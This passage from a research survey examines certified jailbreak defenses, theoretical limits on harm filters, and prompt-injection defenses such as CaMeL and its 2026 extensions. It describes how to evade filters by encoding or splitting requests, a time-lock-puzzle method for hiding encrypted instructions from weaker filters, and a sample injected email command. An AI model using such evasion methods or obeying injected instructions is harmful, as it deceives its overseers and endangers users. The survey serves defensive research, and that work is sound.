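| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 60 | 52 | 19.8 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 6 | 12 | 37 | 19.3 |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0 | 20 | 22 | 38 | 36.7 |

Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing degrades ordinary answers far less than SmoothLLM or erase-and-check does. Fluent attacks still succeed against all three defenses without contradicting their theorems. SmoothLLM's theorem assumes that the adversarial suffix is fragile, erase-and-check's covers only additions to requests that the filter recognizes, and disrupt-and-rectify smoothing's does not apply when most copies fail to refuse.

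### Bounds for whole conversations

An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages. If a model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, whatever the attacker types, it stays safe for all n turns with probability at least pⁿ. With p = 0.95, this lower bound is about 60% for 10 turns and 36% for 20.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this by grouping similar conversation states and bounding each group separately. They also define β, a lower limit on the probability that a turn leaves the conversation safe and preserves most of its distance from the unsafe states. They prove a bound of βⁿ, which they say is better than pⁿ when β is larger than p.

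β can never be larger than p if both follow their definitions. A turn that stays safe and preserves the distance is also a turn that stays safe, so the first event can't be more likely than the second. In the experiments on Llama 2, β was 0.79 and p was 0.78, so at least one of these values must be wrong. The definitions need the worst case over all conversations and all permitted messages, but Liu and colleagues estimated β by sampling, which can miss the worst case.

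The resulting bounds are weak even if they hold. The best bound gave GPT-4o a probability of at least 0.55 of staying safe for five turns. For Llama 2, the bound fell from 0.36 after five turns to 0.02 after 20.

The formal guarantee also covers only an attacker who makes up to five character edits to each reference message. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that it does not cover attacks on meaning. They tested one such attack, Crescendo, and GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations. They present this as evidence that the bound holds, but the result can't confirm or refute the bound because Crescendo is not an attack it covers.

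### Changes in wording and the judge of harm

None of the guarantees that limit what the attacker may change covers paraphrasing. A reworded request may differ from the original in almost every token, contain no suffix and need far more than five character edits. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this on six open models with publicly available jailbreak prompts written in fluent language. The harmful content was in the meaning of the whole prompt, so SmoothLLM and erase-and-check had no separate part to scramble or remove, and their certificates did not apply. The researchers did not adapt the prompts to the defenses, so an attacker who did could probably do better.

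A larger perturbation set covering every paraphrase would need a definition of "same meaning". For images, constructing a distance that matches human labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, and nothing suggests that text is easier. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two requests can mean the same thing without sharing any words.

The judge is a harder problem, because even a guarantee against unlimited perturbations would leave it unsolved. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched responses for particular phrases. Most now use another language model to classify responses, which makes the definition circular because a response counts as harmful if a model trained to recognize harm labels it harmful.

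A proof that relies on such a judge applies only to the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong in either direction. A judge that checks for an apology will count a response as safe even if it apologizes and then gives the dangerous instructions. When Robey and colleagues scrambled prompts heavily, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and several common judges are known to count such replies as successful jailbreaks. In Liu and colleagues' work, replacing the keyword judge with a neural classifier lowered the five-turn bound for the same Llama 2 model from 0.36 to 0.33.

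Using the same judge in the defense and in the evaluation makes the result meaningless. Rando and colleagues describe a system that rejects every response its judge labels unsafe. If researchers evaluate the system with that same judge, it gets a perfect score even when it lets through harmful responses that the judge mislabeled as safe.

### Which lessons from images carry over

Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are harder to study than adversarial images. An image attack is interesting only if the picture still shows the same thing, so researchers have a reason to consider small changes. A language model should never give out dangerous instructions, whatever the prompt, so a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to. Kumar and colleagues make the related point that a jailbreak does not have to look innocent to a person, so the added text can be longer than the request.

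There is a reasonable argument that jailbreak defenses avoid some of the problems image defenses face. Text is discrete, and a short prompt has far fewer parts than an image. An attacker writing a 20-token suffix makes 20 choices from a fixed vocabulary, but an attacker altering an image can adjust every pixel value by a tiny amount. Attacks that add up many tiny changes have no direct equivalent when each change must replace a whole token. The dimension barrier for ℓ∞ smoothing also does not apply in the same form.

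The discreteness of text can help a defender. Because an attacker adds whole tokens, erase-and-check can remove them exactly and recover the original request. This works only while the number of possible edits is small, and paraphrasing allows too many. Testing every possible suffix is also infeasible, because even a short one can have 10⁹⁰ possibilities.

The discreteness of text also makes defenses harder to evaluate. Gradient attacks work well on images, but Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random. People still find stronger attacks by hand. A low success rate for an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness in a language model than in an image classifier. When outside researchers tailored attacks to jailbreak defenses that had no proofs, they often found that the original evaluations had overstated the protection.

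Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers seeking scientific understanding should work on narrow, well-defined problems, as they did with ℓp balls. Bounded additions to a prompt are one such problem, and erase-and-check solves it except where its filter makes errors. Rando and colleagues also argue that jailbreaks may not be easier to prevent than image attacks, even if some outputs are unacceptable in every context, because an attacker can divide a harmful request into questions that are each harmless. A judge that reads one answer at a time could then correctly approve every answer.

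## Limits on filtering and guarantees from system design

Certified jailbreak defenses cover only narrow attacks, such as adding a short block of text to a request that a filter already recognizes as harmful. Some researchers have tried to prove that whole classes of defense must fail against some jailbreak. Others assume that attackers will fool the model and build the guarantee into the software around it.

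### Rare behavior and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Each P assigns a probability to every possible text, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has read a prompt. Safety training makes α very small. A prompt then changes the weights by Bayes' rule. After prompt s, the odds in favor of the ill-behaved part are

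α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s).

A sentence that is much more typical of the ill-behaved part raises these odds. If each such sentence multiplies them by about e^β, a prompt of

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to misalign the model. Its average behavior, scored from −1 for bad to +1 for good, then comes within ε of a level that the ill-behaved part never rises above. With α at two in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only one or two more.

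This theorem assumes that the ill-behaved part of the model keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt, and that it stays distinguishable from the well-behaved part however long the text gets. People often summarize the theorem as "any behavior with nonzero probability can be elicited", which leaves out these conditions. If a model writes a harmful sentence one time in a million whatever the prompt, no prompt makes that behavior more likely. The theorem doesn't cover this model, because no fixed share of it produces harmful text sentence after sentence.

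The premises are plausible because real language models adapt strongly to their prompts, but nobody can extract the two parts from a real model to check. Wolf and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to show the bad side of a trait they call agreeableness, then fed sentences sampled from it to the ordinary chat model. The chat model began behaving badly after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. This supports the mechanism, though a disagreeable tone is much easier to elicit than instructions for a weapon.

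Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model, but a limit of three or four sentences would make most products useless. A fixed prompt that tells the model to behave well delayed the change by only about one sentence. Sampling n responses and returning the best one adds (log n)/β sentences to the attack, or about 1.4 for a thousand responses at β = 5. This result assumes the system always returns one of the n responses, so it does not cover a system that can reject them all. The security of such a system depends on how well it detects harm.

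### Judging what a text means

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably recognize harm from the meaning of a text. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior is permitted. So no filter can always tell harmful code from harmless code.

The theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not rule out a filter that, like a sound but incomplete verifier, rejects every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a filter would reject many harmless programs.

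Their next theorem applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any way the user requests, and that a harmful text remains harmful when encoded if the user can decode it. For any output, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that output, and the filter can't detect whether the user knows the code. So if any text is forbidden, a safe filter must forbid every output.

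In an example from Glukhov and colleagues, the user sends "doodqlpdovduhhtxdo", which is "all animals are equal" with each letter moved three places along the alphabet. The model decodes it and continues the quotation in a code of its own. A filter could block this exchange by rejecting text that isn't ordinary language. An attacker can respond by hiding the message in ordinary sentences, but then the model has to carry out a more complicated encoding without mistakes. A filter could also read the user's instructions, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters that see both the prompt and the output.

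Instead of using a code, an attacker can split a request into harmless parts, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. For example, a user could request the components of ransomware in separate conversations and then assemble them. But the attacker must already know how the pieces fit together, which limits how much a beginner gains. At the extreme, an attacker who asks for single letters learns nothing, because assembling them requires already knowing the forbidden text.

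### Filters weaker than the model

Most providers want a filter that runs much faster than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve.

The puzzle is to find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, the product of two secret primes p and q. The solver has to start with r and square it t times in a row, taking the remainder after each squaring, and extra processors don't help. The creator knows p and q, so they can first reduce the exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 reduces to 4, so the creator computes 2⁴ = 16, while the solver needs ten squarings to get the same answer. The creator's shortcut saves far more work when the primes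 and t are large.

The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with its solution.
2. The attacker generates an ordinary-looking prompt with a language model, but replaces the random numbers that normally determine its choice of words with the puzzle and the encrypted request. Both look random, so the prompt looks like any other.
3. The target model works out which random numbers produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

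A filter without time to solve the puzzle can do barely better than chance at telling this prompt from an innocent one.

The proof applies only when the filter has far less computing power than the model. It covers filters whose running time is below t^c, where t is the number of squarings needed to solve the puzzle and c is some constant smaller than 1. If c were one half and the puzzle took a trillion squarings, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million steps, but not a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power.

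If the filter is as strong as the model, it can solve the puzzle and this theorem no longer applies. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would itself need to be aligned, and that its owner might as well use it in place of the model. A provider might still use both, because two systems trained for different purposes may fail on different prompts. Two further theorems rule out even filters with much more computing power, but they require the model either to share a secret key with the attacker or to publish a key of its own. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plant a key in the model by poisoning its training data.

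The cryptographic assumption remains unproven. Ball and colleagues cite decades of experience in its favor, but anyone who can factor n can use the puzzle creator's shortcut, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could factor n. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to those puzzles. The version with a shared secret key needs only one-way functions, a much weaker assumption, so it could still hold if someone found a fast way to factor.

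The least realistic premise is the model itself. Ball and colleagues construct a model that searches prompts for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions in them, while behaving normally on almost every other prompt. They show that such a model can exist but don't claim that any deployed model is one. They defend the construction by citing a 2016 theft in which a seemingly contrived flaw in Ethereum contracts was used to steal over $60 million. The result is most relevant to someone who must guard an untrusted model without seeing inside it. A company that trained its own model can also inspect the model's internal computations, which the filter in the theorem can't do.

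Their theorem about output filters holds even for filters stronger than the model. It defines harm by a message hidden in the output that no efficient program can detect. This definition could fit a business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee, but not a typical jailbreak. A person has to understand dangerous instructions to follow them, so a sufficiently capable filter can understand them too.

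### A proposed floor under harmful output

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) combines ideas from this earlier work. It assumes that safety training changes the probabilities of responses but never reduces one to zero, so every harmful response remains possible. It claims that for any filter that may query the model at most q times per prompt, the rate of harmful output stays above some positive constant.

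This claim is false as stated. A filter that answers every prompt with the same refusal makes no queries and never returns anything harmful. The claim becomes plausible if the filter must return one of the model's responses, but the constant can then be very small. If a tenth of the responses to a prompt are harmful and the filter detects them perfectly, the chance that all 64 samples are harmful is 10⁻⁶⁴.

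The rates were much higher in the experiments. The table shows the share of harmful outputs when the filter sampled up to q responses and returned the one with the lowest risk score.

| Model | q = 1 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues describe this as a plateau above zero. But for the largest model, the rate fell by another quarter between 16 and 64 queries, so the data don't show where it would stop falling. The filter chose responses by keyword, and the researchers also scored harm by keyword. The results show the limits of a simple filter, and a stronger one might do much better.

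### What a provider can limit

None of these theorems limits how often an attacker may try. A provider can limit requests, close accounts and restrict the form of the output, and each measure works better against some attacks than others.

Rate limits are most useful against slow extraction. Glukhov and colleagues describe a worst case in which the filter permits only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no". The attacker asks the model to compose a forbidden text and reveal one bit of it per conversation. A text of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 24,000 requests, or 120 days at 200 requests a day. The model would also have to compose exactly the same text every time. Limits on accounts also make trial and error harder, although an attacker can open more accounts.

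These limits do little against the prompts in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which fit into a single message. A mosaic prompt may need only a few requests, but a provider that monitors users across conversations has some chance of connecting them. Glukhov and colleagues recommend such monitoring and access controls. The provider can't enforce any of this on models that people download and run themselves.

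A provider can get a guarantee by restricting the output enough. Glukhov and colleagues propose a fixed list of approved templates with blanks for names and dates, which the provider can check one by one. If the inputs are restricted in the same way, the provider can replace the model with a lookup table, but such a system would have little use as a general assistant.

### Prompt injection and CaMeL

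An agent is a language model that acts for a user, for example by reading email, searching the web or sending messages. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in data that the model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. An email might contain the sentence "forward all messages to this address". Some researchers also use the term for hostile instructions that the user types. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a 2026 paper on multi-agent systems, calls this direct prompt injection.

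In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database executes text from a web form as a command. Engineers stopped SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model receives both in one stream of text. Willison argues that a detector catching 99% of prompt injections is not good enough, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%.

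Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. This protects the plan but not the data. If the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the email's author can trick it into returning a different address.

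CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check on the data. Suppose the user writes, "Find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting."

1. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
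2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags the email as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return an email address. The interpreter gives this address the same tag, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask the user for approval.

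If the email contains the instruction to forward all messages, the quarantined model may follow it, but the program has no forwarding step and the model cannot add one. The model can return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, but then the policy check stops the reminder. The guarantee therefore holds even if the quarantined model always follows injected instructions, provided that the interpreter is correct, the tags are accurate, the policies are sensible and the user's request is trustworthy.

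The guarantee doesn't cover whether the content is true. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the email's author can make the quarantined model falsely report that a supplier has changed its bank account. The program runs as planned and no data goes anywhere forbidden, but the user may pay the wrong person. Debenedetti and colleagues also warn, in a passage that Willison quotes, that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who see too many approval requests may start approving everything.

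### Extensions and criticisms in 2026

The CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-like tasks for agents. Those tasks suit CaMeL because the agent can usually plan them in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts the method to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so its program has to cover everything that might appear there. The average plan grew from about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo to 41 tool calls and 40 branches. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the adapted system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading undefended models.

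It also had a new weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can influence which of the program's branches runs, but can't add steps to it. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because the plan included closing such notices. In another, small changes to an advertisement's pixels misled the model that reads the screen, so adversarial images can still threaten a system whose plan is secure. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a click can do different things. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model, but such checks offer no guarantee.

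*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove where information flows in CaMeL's programs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a related system, gives a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents write. It also argues that a fixed division into two models is too rigid.

CaMeL checks its policies only when the program is about to use a tool, so a plan to disconnect a computer from a company's network might run for a long time before failing for lack of approval. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to check the whole plan before it starts. It uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through a simplified version of the plan. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives it as a counterexample and tries again. The simplification can cause the checker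 to reject some safe plans.

When several agents work together, the boundary between trusted and untrusted text can disappear. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a case in which one agent reads an instruction hidden in a database and passes it to a second agent, whose planning model receives it as if it were a trusted request.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) precisely defines what such defenses should prevent. It compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak. Suppose an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing new, because the attacker could have obtained it by requesting a meeting, but an injected instruction to send a password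 reset code leaks something the reference agent would not.

Dongol proved that an agent meets this definition if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it has permanently lost access to every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that whether the model follows an injection doesn't depend on the secrets. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the theory, which is about 31,600 lines long. The definition covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an injection that deletes files. An agent that can do nothing also meets the definition, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

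The formal analysis also revealed a leak. Suppose the user must approve the exact text of each reply, and an injection tries to send a secret instead. The system blocks the message unless the secret is identical to the approved reply. In that case, the message goes out one step early, and an attacker who can time the messages learns that the two texts match.

### Why the design does not stop jailbreaks

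CaMeL works because it can separate the trusted user from the email's untrusted sender, and the interpreter keeps the email from changing the user's program. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the privileged model would turn the harmful request into a program and the interpreter would run it as written. Nikolaou and colleagues state explicitly that their threat model, like CaMeL's, trusts the user's prompt.

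A policy can check where an email is going without understanding its contents. But when a user asks for instructions for making a weapon, the forbidden output goes to the person who asked for it, and the model may need no tools or private data to write it. A policy against this would have to judge what the text means, which is the same problem filters face.

System design can still limit what a hostile user does through the model. Glukhov and colleagues propose access controls that give each user and tool a security level, and a tool accepts commands only from users at its own level or above. A bank can use such rules to stop its chatbot from opening other customers' accounts, even after a successful jailbreak. However, the rules don't prevent the chatbot from repeating dangerous information it learned in training.
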